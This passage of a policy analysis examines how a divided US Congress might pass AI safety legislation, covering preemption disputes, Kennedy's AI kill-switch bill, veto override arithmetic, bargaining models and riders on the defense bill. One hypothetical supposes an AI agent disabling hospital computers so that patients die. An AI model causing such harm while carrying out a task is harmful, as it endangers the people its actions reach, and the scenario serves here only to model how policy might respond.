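
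Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but thought she had acted without a consensus. He said the commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year. Trahan's bill may therefore compete with a second Democratic plan, and Jeffries could delay a vote until the two sides agree.

Democrats who back preemption may lose support among their own voters. In a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in December 2025, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who backed a bill to stop states from regulating AI, while 15% said they would be more likely to. But Demand Progress campaigns against such bills, and the question did not include a strong federal law in exchange.

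Trahan's revised bill avoids the main Democratic complaint because it leaves stronger state laws in place, but it lacks the preemption that Scalise called "really important". Restoring preemption would gain Republican votes and lose Democratic ones. If it attracted ten Republican senators and drove away seven Democrats, for example, the bill would have 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needs.

The second division is over data center construction. In March, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on new data centers. Their bill would stop construction until AI was "safe and effective", its economic gains reached workers and data centers no longer raised electricity prices, according to an article on the website of the radio station WCBM. Officials could argue for years about whether the country had met those conditions. Ro Khanna of California,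 another prominent progressive, has criticized the centers but stopped short of calling for a moratorium, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

A moratorium has little chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate. The new Democratic senators include moderates from Republican-leaning states, such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, and Trump objects to limits on construction more consistently than to almost anything else in the AI debate. Demands for a moratorium could still hurt a testing bill. If five Democratic senators refused to vote for the bill without a moratorium, Schumer would need nine Republican votes instead of four.

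Sweeping proposals do not always split along party lines. Sanders also wants the government to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and Trump told reporters in June that he planned to discuss federal stakes with the industry.

Testing seems to be the easiest part of the agenda for Democrats to agree on. Van Hollen's plan included mandatory independent evaluation, Hickenlooper asked for a strong system of outside evaluators, and Cantwell's framework gives the federal government a role in testing. Lieu and Foushee, who had rejected Trahan's June draft, signed a letter with her and Obernolte in September. Democrats still have to settle the harder questions of who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

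### The September 2026 stalemate

Congress had a chance to act on AI in September, when public alarm was high. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate proposals on September 15. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a safety bill. None of the three proposals was scheduled for a vote.

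Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the narrowest of the bills, would have made companies build a "kill switch" into their most advanced models and left the companies, not the government, in control of it. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

On the evening of September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The next day he called it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, and said that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He also warned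 that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026).

The same day, seven House Democrats, including Lori Trahan, and three Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, pressed House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office. If so, the main obstacle in the House was its leaders' control over which bills get a vote. Democrats take over that control in January.

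Warner sought unanimous consent to pass another AI safety bill on September 29, the day technology executives signed the White House accord. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election.

Paul's objection alone blocked Kennedy's bill, though headlines said the Senate had blocked it. The other senators never voted, so the episode is poor evidence of how many of them oppose a shutdown requirement. Kennedy gave sponsors a more discouraging sign when he told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything about AI.

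In 2027, Schumer could send the same bill through committee and then bring it to the floor. Hearings would meet part of Paul's objection, and he would need 40 other senators to block the bill. If Kennedy and all 56 Democrats voted for cloture, it would need three more Republicans. Hawley is an obvious candidate, though his support for his own safety bill doesn't guarantee his vote for this one. Nathaniel Moran and Lieu have worked on a similar requirement in the House, so a shutdown bill could start the year with sponsors from both parties in both chambers.

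## The veto, the override and the bargaining around them

Once Congress has passed an AI bill, the president has to accept or reject the whole text. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need the votes of 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him. Congress has rarely overridden a veto. Trump says he will veto the Democrats' first bills and then make deals, so the threat of a veto could shape an AI bill well before it reaches him.

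### The president's ten days

Lawyers call the step of sending a finished bill to the president presentment. Article I, Section 7 of the Constitution then gives the president ten days to act, not counting Sundays. If Congress presented Lori Trahan's testing bill to Trump on Monday, March 1, 2027, he would have until the end of Friday, March 12. There are four possible outcomes:

- Trump signs the bill, and it becomes law.
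- He vetoes it by returning it, with his objections, to the chamber where it began.
- He does nothing while Congress is in session, and the bill becomes law without his signature.
- He does nothing, and Congress adjourns before the ten days are up in a way that prevents him from returning the bill. The bill then dies. This is a pocket veto, and Congress can't override it.

Letting a bill become law unsigned could suit a president who dislikes it but doesn't want the blame for stopping it.

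A pocket veto is unlikely to matter in 2027. In modern practice, officers of the House and Senate can receive veto messages during recesses, so a president can use a pocket veto only after a Congress has adjourned for the last time, which for the new Congress will be around the end of 2028. But some presidents have disagreed. Brookings (2024) notes that they returned bills during temporary adjournments and considered them pocket-vetoed, while Congress treated the vetoes as ordinary ones. Democrats could avoid such a dispute by not sending Trump an AI bill just before a long break.

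Trump also can't strike out the parts of a bill he dislikes. Congress gave Bill Clinton a line-item veto over spending, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1998. If Trahan's bill reached Trump with a testing requirement and a power to pause models, he would have to take both or neither.

After an ordinary veto, the chamber where the bill began holds the first override vote, which is recorded. If the override fails there, the other chamber doesn't vote. Congressional leaders don't have to hold a vote, and they often skip it when they expect to lose.

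### How many Republicans an override needs

The Constitution requires two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which provides nonpartisan research to Congress, explains that Congress and the courts have taken this to mean two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided there is a quorum. The table assumes that everyone votes, every Democrat supports the override, and Republicans win both undecided House races in Louisiana.

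| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 260 | 56 |
| Votes needed to override | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 30 | 11 |
| Republican seats | 175 | 44 |
| Share of Republicans needed | 17% | 25% |

A Democratic upset in one of the Louisiana races would reduce the House figure to 29. The Senate is still the harder chamber, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

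Absences lower the number of votes needed to override a veto. If three Republican senators were absent and the other 97 voted, 65 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who wanted the bill but feared Trump could help a little by missing the vote. Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

These numbers are favorable by recent standards. When Democrats took over Congress in January 2007, with two years left in George W. Bush's presidency, they had 233 House seats and 51 Senate seats. They needed 57 Republican representatives and 16 Republican senators to override a veto.

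### How often Congress has overridden a veto

Presidents have vetoed 2,599 bills since 1789. This count adds the two vetoes President Trump has issued in his second term to the 2,597 earlier ones listed in the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. The total includes 1,066 pocket vetoes. The table covers only regular vetoes, which Congress had a chance to override.

| Period | Regular vetoes | Overridden | Share |
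|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1789 | 1,533 | 112 | 7% |
| Since 1961 | 268 | 39 | 15% |
| Bush, 2007–08 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Trump's first term | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Trump's second term so far | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The long-run override rate is misleadingly low because earlier presidents vetoed bills in very large numbers, including hundreds by Grover Cleveland alone (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The rate since 1961 is a better guide, but it isn't the probability that Congress would override a veto of an AI bill. Presidents sometimes sign a bill because they expect to lose an override vote, and the table omits those cases. Congress also passes some bills knowing that the president will veto them and that it can't override him.

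The overrides in Bush's last two years are less encouraging for Democrats than their number suggests, because the bills funded things that benefit every state. They paid for water projects, farm programs (twice, because Congress had sent Bush an incomplete text the first time) and Medicare. The House voted 361 to 54 to override the water bill veto, and the Senate voted 79 to 14, with 34 Republican senators opposing Bush (McMaster 2007, *Congress Overrides Bush Veto*). Trent Lott, the Senate Republicans' second-ranking leader, voted to override but promised to support Bush on most other vetoes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate hands Bush his first veto override*.

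Bush won when the two parties disagreed about policy. In May 2007 he vetoed a war funding bill that set a timetable for withdrawing from Iraq. Democrats couldn't override him, so they dropped the timetable, and he signed the funding later that month. A testing requirement for AI models is more like the Iraq timetable than the water bill. It sends no money to anyone's district, and Trump has made opposition to mandatory rules part of his public identity.

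Republicans have also been more loyal to Trump than they were to Bush. In December 2025 he vetoed two minor bills, one on the cost of a water pipeline in Colorado and one on land for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both had passed the House and Senate without a recorded vote (Ballotpedia, *Donald Trump*), which usually means hardly anyone objects. Lauren Boebert, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the pipeline bill, called it "completely non-controversial". Trump gave cost as a reason for both vetoes and also accused the tribe of obstructing his immigration policy. *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term* (Price and Kinnard, 2025) observed that the vetoes had the effect of punishing backers of the bills who had opposed him on other issues.

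The House voted on overriding both vetoes on January 8, 2026, and both attempts failed. Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 9* (2026) shows a vote of 248 to 177 on the pipeline bill, with 35 Republicans for the override and 177 against. Only 24 Republicans voted to override on the Florida bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s second-term vetoes stay intact after House fails to override*. The House had passed both bills in July 2025, so many Republicans had switched sides in less than six months. They did so despite pleas from their colleagues, according to Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026).

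An AI bill's sponsors should therefore not assume that a lopsided first vote would hold after a veto. If the new House passed Trahan's bill with 300 votes, that would be enough for the House to override a veto, but some of the Republicans might vote differently once Trump had objected. Before the bill reaches the president, sponsors should ask each Republican who supported it whether they would vote for it again if he vetoed it.

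On a more hopeful reading of the January votes, 35 Republicans added to 260 Democrats would make 295 votes in the new House, five more than an override needs. But there will be fewer House Republicans. Thirty-five was 16% of them at the time, and the same share of 175 would be 28, leaving an override two votes short. A House override is conceivable, even on a bill Trump cares about more than a pipeline, but nearly every Democrat would have to vote for it.

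Evidence from the Senate is less encouraging. On June 23, 2026, senators voted 50 to 48 for a resolution calling for an end to the war in Iran. Trump had lunch with Republican senators at the Capitol the next day, and within hours the Senate rejected a similar resolution. *US Senate Sides with Trump in Fresh Vote on Iran War Powers* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) called this an apparent U-turn. *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had berated the Republicans over their opposition. If a few Republicans gave way that quickly on a largely symbolic vote, finding 11 to defy him on a binding law would be very difficult. The election may have weakened his hold on them since, but nobody has tested that yet.

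### The defense bill Trump lost

Congress has overridden a Trump veto once, on the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2021. In December 2020, weeks after losing the presidential election, Trump threatened to veto the bill unless it repealed Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. He believed the platforms were biased against him. He also objected to the bill's plan to rename military bases that honored Confederate officers, and to its limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea.

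Republican leaders refused to add the repeal. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that Section 230 had nothing to do with the military. The House passed the bill 335 to 78 and the Senate passed it 84 to 13, and Trump vetoed it on December 23. The House voted to override the veto on December 28, 322 to 87, and the Senate did the same on January 1, 2021, 81 to 13, both well above the required two-thirds. Trump got none of the changes he had asked for, and the override also enacted a law on coordinating federal AI research that was part of the defense bill.

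Support for the defense bill hardly fell after the veto, whereas support for the pipeline bill collapsed. Timing is part of the explanation, since Trump had less than a month left in office after the 2020 veto but will have more than a year left in 2027. He has also shown that he can end a Republican's career. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who often opposed him, lost his 2026 primary to a challenger Trump had backed. The subject of the bill mattered too, because Congress had passed a defense bill every year for six decades, and a Republican could agree with Trump about Section 230 and still think the troops needed the bill.

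Two possible Republican allies, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, were among the 13 senators who voted to sustain Trump's veto. Both proposed AI safety measures in September 2026. Hawley shared Trump's dislike of Section 230, so his vote doesn't show how he would treat a veto of an AI bill. Still, it would be unwise to count either senator toward the 11 without confirming his support.

### "Mr. Veto"

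In a New York Post podcast clip that Fox News aired on November 1, two days before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to Political Wire's *Trump Warns He'll Become 'Mr. Veto'* (2026). Tom Sanders's *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms* (2026) reports that Trump predicted Democrats would keep sending bills and he would keep vetoing them, until "after a month or two" they came over and "you make a deal". He thought this "probably would happen".

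Trump predicted bargaining as well as vetoes, and he repeated that prediction after the election. At a press conference on November 20, he said he would veto the first bills and then, "after a month or so", start naming changes that would win his signature (Skinner, 2026, *Trump says Democrats could help him get more done*). A week later he was calling himself "Veto Corleone", after the Mafia boss in *The Godfather*, while again signaling that he was willing to work with Democrats (Reed, 2026, *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*).

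Trump has a reason to talk this way whatever he intends, because Democrats may offer him more at the start if they believe he will veto everything. His forecast is also general. Skinner lists health care, immigration and a tax incentive for making films as subjects for possible deals, but not AI.

Timing could still help an AI bill. *Dems Campaigned on Affordability. But Can They Deliver?* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries has proposed spending the first 100 days, which would end in mid-April, on health coverage, food assistance, tariffs and the war in Iran. If Trump's forecast is right, he would veto bills on those subjects first, and an AI bill that reached him in the summer would arrive after both sides had begun to negotiate. If he is wrong, Democrats will know by then and can change their plans. Janssen also reports that some Democrats already want to fit their agenda to the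 veto.

### What divided governments have enacted

The deals Trump expects have precedents. Tom Sanders lists several major laws that presidents signed after their party lost both chambers, including Clinton's welfare reform in 1996, Bush's energy law in 2007 and Barack Obama's education law in 2015. Clinton vetoed two versions of welfare reform before signing the third.

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew concluded that divided government made little difference to the number of important laws Congress enacted. He identified 267 such laws between 1946 and 1990. Each two-year Congress enacted an average of about 13 when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and about 12 when control was divided.

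His critics object that he counted only successes. A Congress that passes 12 laws has done worse if it faced 20 serious problems than if it faced 13. In *Stalemate* (2003), Sarah Binder used New York Times editorials to estimate each period's agenda, then measured the share of issues on which Congress failed to act. She found that Congress failed to act more often under divided government, and also when the parties were further apart. In a 2000 article, William Howell and colleagues counted the most significant laws separately and found that divided government reduced their number by about 30%.

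The critics' result seems more relevant to AI. In the period Mayhew studied, many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans made it easier to form majorities across party lines, but few of either remain. Even with a 30% reduction, divided government would still produce most of the major laws that unified government would. Unified government doesn't guarantee many laws either. Tom Sanders cites a Pew Research Center count showing that the outgoing Republican Congress had enacted 121 laws by the autumn, the second-lowest total in four decades.

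### The members whose votes decide

Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, offered an explanation for these patterns in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If the 100 senators stood in a line from the one who wants the strictest AI law to the one who wants the weakest, a bill would need the support of the 60th to get past a filibuster. It would then need either the president's signature or, to override a veto, the support of the 67th senator and the 290th member in a similar line of the House. Krehbiel calls these members pivots. In his model, which party has the majority matters much less than what the pivots and the president want.

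Suppose AI laws are placed on a scale of strictness where current law is 0 and the Democrats' ideal is 9. A bill at 4 might require developers to report incidents and allow outside testing, and one at 8 might also let the government pause a model. Suppose also that everyone judges a bill only by its distance from their own ideal. A person whose ideal is 2 finds 0 and 4 equally good, so they will accept any bill up to 4. In general, each player accepts a bill up to twice their ideal.

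Now suppose that the president's ideal is 2 and the 60th senator's is 4. The president will sign a bill up to 4, and the 60th senator will accept one up to 8. Without a veto, Democrats could pass an 8. With a veto, the result depends on the 67th senator. If that senator is also at 2, an override can't achieve more than the president would sign, and the strongest possible law is 4. If the 67th senator is at 3, Congress can override a veto of any bill up to 6, and the strongest possible law is 6. (The example assumes that the 290th representative is at least as favorable as the 67th senator.)

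The president can therefore make concessions without losing an override vote. If he knows Congress would override his veto of a 6, he may prefer to sign it and take some credit. Winning over the 61st or 62nd senator doesn't raise the limit in this example, so the sponsor has to move the president or the 67th senator.

In this model, a modest law passed in 2027 could prevent a stronger one later, even if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. Suppose Democrats accept a 4 in 2027. The law is then exactly what the 60th senator wants, so that senator will block anything stricter. If Democrats had left the law at 0, the same senator would have accepted an 8 in 2029.

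If Democrats waited, AI developers would face no new federal duties for two years, during a period of very fast progress, and Democrats might lose the election. If they instead passed a modest law now, they could give it an expiry date, so that a later Congress would again be choosing between a new law and none. Real senators may also change their minds once they have seen a modest law work.

### Why a president might veto a bill he could accept

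Krehbiel's model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. But Democrats don't know what Trump would sign, and he may not know either. Charles Cameron developed a theory of bargaining under this kind of uncertainty in *Veto Bargaining* (2000).

A president can veto a bill he would accept in order to get a better offer. In the example, he would accept a 4 but would much prefer a 2. If he vetoes a 4, Democrats may conclude that they misjudged him, and that his ideal is really 1 and his limit 2. If they then send him a 2, he gets the law he wanted. Cameron examined bills from 1945 to 1992 and found that presidents vetoed few bills overall but, under divided government, a substantial share of the most important ones. Congress often responded to a veto or a veto threat with concessions.

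Under this theory, Trump might still accept another AI bill after a first veto in 2027, so Democrats would learn more from his reasons than from the veto itself. If he objected in his veto message to one provision, such as the power to pause models, they could remove it and try again. If he called AI safety a hoax, a revised bill would have little chance.

Formal veto threats are also more informative than social media posts. The White House makes them in statements of administration policy, which it sends to Congress on pending bills and publishes online. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes a firm threat from a statement that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. The weaker wording leaves room to negotiate, so an AI bill's sponsor who sees it should ask the White House what would change the recommendation.

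Bargaining can also fail because one side prefers the fight. In *The Politics of Blame* (2001), Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty describe how Congress may send a president a popular bill that he is bound to veto, so that voters will see him as extreme. Bush's vetoes of a children's health insurance bill in 2007 fit this account fairly well. After the first veto, Democrats passed a revised version, which Bush also vetoed. A Republican senator complained that the revised bill spent more money to cover fewer children and was meant to prove a political point (Congressional Record, 2007). Democrats settled for an extension of the existing program, campaigned on the issue, and passed their expansion in early 2009. Obama signed it within weeks of taking office.

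Some Democrats may find that precedent attractive for AI, because a veto of a testing bill would give them a simple message for 2028, whereas a compromise would let Trump share the credit. Whether the party's leaders would rather pass a law or campaign on a veto may matter as much as what Trump would sign.

### What a serious accident would change

Suppose an AI agent disabled the computers of several hospitals and patients died. In the model, such an accident could raise the limit on a new law in two ways. It could change what people want, so that a president whose ideal was 2 now preferred 3. It could also show that existing safeguards were weaker than people had thought. If current law turned out to provide protection of −2 rather than 0, a president whose ideal was still 2 would be four steps away from it and would accept anything up to 6.

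The president could also respond alone, which could make a law harder to pass. If a president who prefers a protection level of 2 raised the current level to 1 by executive order, he would be only one step from current policy and would accept no law above 3. The table compares these cases.

| Situation | President accepts up to | 60th senator accepts up to | 67th senator accepts up to | Strongest possible law |
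|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67th senator at 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 67th senator at 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accident moves only the president, to 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Accident reveals current protection of −2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Executive order raises protection to 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

A real accident would probably do several of these things at once. Its effect would depend on whether Americans were visibly harmed, whether investigators could quickly show that an AI system was responsible, and whose system it was. An accident with a Chinese model might strengthen the argument for staying ahead of China, while one at an American company that had signed the White House accord would discredit voluntary promises. The alarm of September 2026 moved Trump only as far as that accord, but it followed a warning rather than a disaster.

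Sponsors would have to move quickly, because public attention fades and a contested bill takes months to pass. A bill that had already been through hearings and committee votes could reach the floor while members still felt pressure to act. This is a good reason to prepare a strong bill in 2027 even if Trump would veto it today.

### What the model leaves out

The scale from 0 to 9 measures only how strict an AI policy is, but actual bills combine several questions, and a member at 2 on testing may care far more about preemption. If Trump wanted a single national standard badly enough, he might accept a 6 on testing in return. The same trade could lose Democratic votes, so the order of senators in the line would change from draft to draft.

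The numbers also represent how people would vote, which can differ from what they believe. A Republican senator might privately favor a 5 but vote like a 2 for fear of a primary challenge. That senator's vote could change suddenly if Trump became less popular with Republican voters or announced that he had no objection. Retiring members have less to fear, so a sponsor looking for the 67th vote should probably start with them.

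The model's weakest assumption is that Trump has a fixed ideal policy. His stance on outside checks changed within about two weeks in September, and he vetoed a pipeline bill that almost nobody opposed. Who sponsors an AI bill, and whether he can present it as his own achievement, might affect his decision as much as the bill's contents.

Finally, the example assumes that the AI bill stands alone, so the president loses only that bill if he vetoes it. He would lose more if the bill also contained something he needed, because he can't sign only part of it.

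## Putting AI rules into bills the president needs

Trump could veto Lori Trahan's testing requirement without losing anything he wanted if Democrats sent it to him as a separate bill, but if they attached it to the annual defense bill, he would have to veto the defense bill to stop it. Republicans tried this tactic twice in 2025 to block state AI laws and failed both times, although they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

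### What a veto would cost

The president might accept a stricter AI rule as a rider than as a separate bill. On the bargaining model's strictness scale, his ideal AI law was at 2 and current law was at 0, so he would sign a separate bill up to 4. If he valued the rest of a defense bill enough to accept 3 more points of strictness, he would sign it with an AI rule up to 7.

This assumes that a veto would leave him with no defense bill at all. If he expects Congress to remove the rider and send the bill back, a veto only delays it by a month. If avoiding that delay is worth half a point to him, his limit is 4.5, hardly better than for a separate bill.

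A rider's power therefore depends on whether Trump believes Democrats would let the larger bill fail. Most Democrats also want to pay soldiers and keep agencies open, so he has reason to doubt that they would. He would probably find the threat more credible for a modest rule with some Republican support than for a power to pause models.

### The bills and their deadlines

| Bill | Deadline | Committees | AI provisions that fit |
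|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for the rest of fiscal 2027 | Probably February or March 2027 | Appropriations | Money for testing, bans on spending for a named purpose |
| Funding for fiscal 2028 | September 30, 2027 | Appropriations | The same |
| Drug and medical device fees | September 30, 2027 | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Rules for AI in medicine |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2028 | Usually December 2027 | Armed Services | Military AI, chip exports, national security testing |
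| Warrantless surveillance authority | Expired in June 2026 | Judiciary and Intelligence | Limits on AI searches of Americans' messages |

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets military policy and authorizes spending, while a separate bill provides most of the money. The Armed Services Committees usually write their versions in the spring and summer, and negotiators settle the final text near the end of the year. A sponsor who wants a provision in the 2027 bill should have text ready by spring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the committees' senior Democrats as Jack Reed of Rhode Island in the Senate and Adam Smith of Washington in the House. Both would normally become chairs in January.

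This bill is best suited to rules on the government's own use of AI. In March 2026, Senator Adam Schiff was considering using it to limit fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Congress could also bar the Pentagon from buying any frontier model that had not passed independent testing. That rule would apply to any developer that wanted military contracts without imposing a duty on the whole industry, although a company could avoid it by giving up those contracts.

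A general testing requirement would be harder to attach to the defense bill because it falls under committees other than Armed Services. By custom, negotiators consult the leaders of those committees, from both parties, before accepting such a provision. For Trahan's bill, that would include the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, probably Ted Cruz. Party leaders can overrule a committee leader's objection, but they seldom want to endanger the defense bill for another committee's rider.

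Appropriations bills come around more often. There are 12 each year, and when Congress doesn't finish them by October 1, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly their existing funding levels. Funding bills are a natural place to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, more staff. They can also bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity, such as the Justice Department's suits against states over their AI laws.

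Such a spending ban has a good precedent. Since December 2014, Congress has used funding bills to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws, and Trump signed renewals of that ban in his first term. But a spending ban lapses with the funding bill unless Congress renews it, and it binds only the government. The rules of both chambers also discourage members from writing new regulatory law into funding bills, although leaders often get around them in a year-end package.

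Reauthorizations renew expiring laws and programs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half of its budget from the fees that drug and device makers pay for reviews, and those fees expire in September 2027. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, Trahan's committee, will write the House renewal. Rules for AI that diagnoses patients would fit well in that bill, but testing rules for frontier AI models would look out of place.

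Two national security laws are closer in subject to AI. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the surveillance authority that lapsed in June may be renewed in this year's closing package. Otherwise, the decision will pass to the new Congress. The other law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, helps companies exchange information about cyberattacks. Trahan and Jay Obernolte's June draft paired AI rules with an extension of that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The pairing makes sense for rules on models that can carry out cyberattacks, and it would give Republicans who care about cybersecurity a reason to keep the package together.

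The government may also reach its borrowing limit in 2027, and Trump would need Congress to raise it. But a bill raising the limit would be a poor place for an AI rule, because a default would do so much damage that Trump could reasonably assume Democrats would drop their demand for the rule.

### Why budget reconciliation helps little

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, which both chambers adopt without the president's signature. The resolution instructs committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts, and senators can't filibuster the resulting bill.

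The Byrd rule limits what that bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the objection, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. More money for CAISI could probably survive, but a testing requirement would almost certainly fail, even if the government collected some fines under it.

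A Democratic reconciliation bill would still need Trump's signature, and he doesn't need the bill unless it contains something he wants. That could be military money. In November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans could pass a large defense package the administration wanted, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. If they can't, Trump would have to ask Democrats for the money in 2027.

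### Two attempts to block state AI laws

The House version of Trump's 2025 budget reconciliation bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A plain ban had no obvious effect on the federal budget, so Cruz rewrote it in the Senate to withhold certain federal broadband money from states that kept enforcing such laws. The parliamentarian allowed the revised provision, but it still needed a majority on the Senate floor.

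Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year moratorium with Cruz that included exemptions. She then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the provision. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

Opposition to the rider was weaker than the vote count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he would lose, and others who liked the idea had no reason to take an unpopular position when it wouldn't change the result. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors and a united Democratic caucus could have removed it. The main lesson for a sponsor in 2027 is that a few members of the majority can remove a rider even when the president and the party's leaders support the larger bill.

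Republicans tried again that autumn to block state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that he was considering putting a moratorium in the defense bill. Trump endorsed the idea, saying "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks. More than 280 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, warned against a moratorium, MeriTalk reported.

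The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority could block it. On November 20, Markey and Warren (2025), two Massachusetts Democrats, asked their colleagues to oppose any version that contained the moratorium, arguing that Democrats had "direct control" over whether it became law. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said he was still looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

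The Senate passed the defense bill without the moratorium, 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). He had publicly asked for the provision, and a week before signing he had issued an executive order with the same goal. This is somewhat encouraging for Democrats, though it is easier for him to sign a bill that lacks something he wants than one that contains something he has denounced.

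Attaching AI rules to a bill Trump needs makes them harder for him to veto, but Senate Republicans could still filibuster the bill before it reaches him. In 2027 they will be able to block bills as Democrats did in 2025, and they could refuse to end debate on a defense bill that included an AI testing requirement.

### The last weeks of the 2026 session

Federal funding expires on December 11. In September, Congress put off the larger budget fight until after the midterms (Kalra 2026, *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*), and it has not finished the 12 annual spending bills. The administration has suggested a stopgap until March 31, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House also wants extra money for defense, including its Golden Dome missile shield.

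Under either date, the new Congress would face a must-pass bill within about three months of convening. That is probably too little time for a full testing law, which would need hearings first, but enough to write a budget for CAISI or a one-year spending ban.

*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune took a procedural step on December 3 toward combining the stopgap with the defense bill, the farm bill and other priorities. The talks also cover a Democratic proposal to deny money for offensive operations against Iran while replenishing munitions. Neither Trump nor House Republicans have agreed to it. Democrats might seek the same kind of bargain on AI, attaching a limit on the president to money he wants.

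The most important AI provisions in the defense bill concern chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relays Bloomberg's report that House and Senate leaders have agreed to include three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
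- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3. Negotiators have not yet published the final text.

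These bills are a useful test of the tactic because the White House opposed them, as Semafor reported in August. They have also had unusual support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI Overwatch 42 to 2 in January, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank, and its Senate sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, worked with Elizabeth Warren. Banks describes his bill as writing Trump's own export restrictions into law, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). If Trump signs the package, it will show that he can accept an AI rule his staff resisted when it is part of a defense bill and supported by an argument about China. A testing requirement could also be added to a defense bill, but it would lack the China argument.

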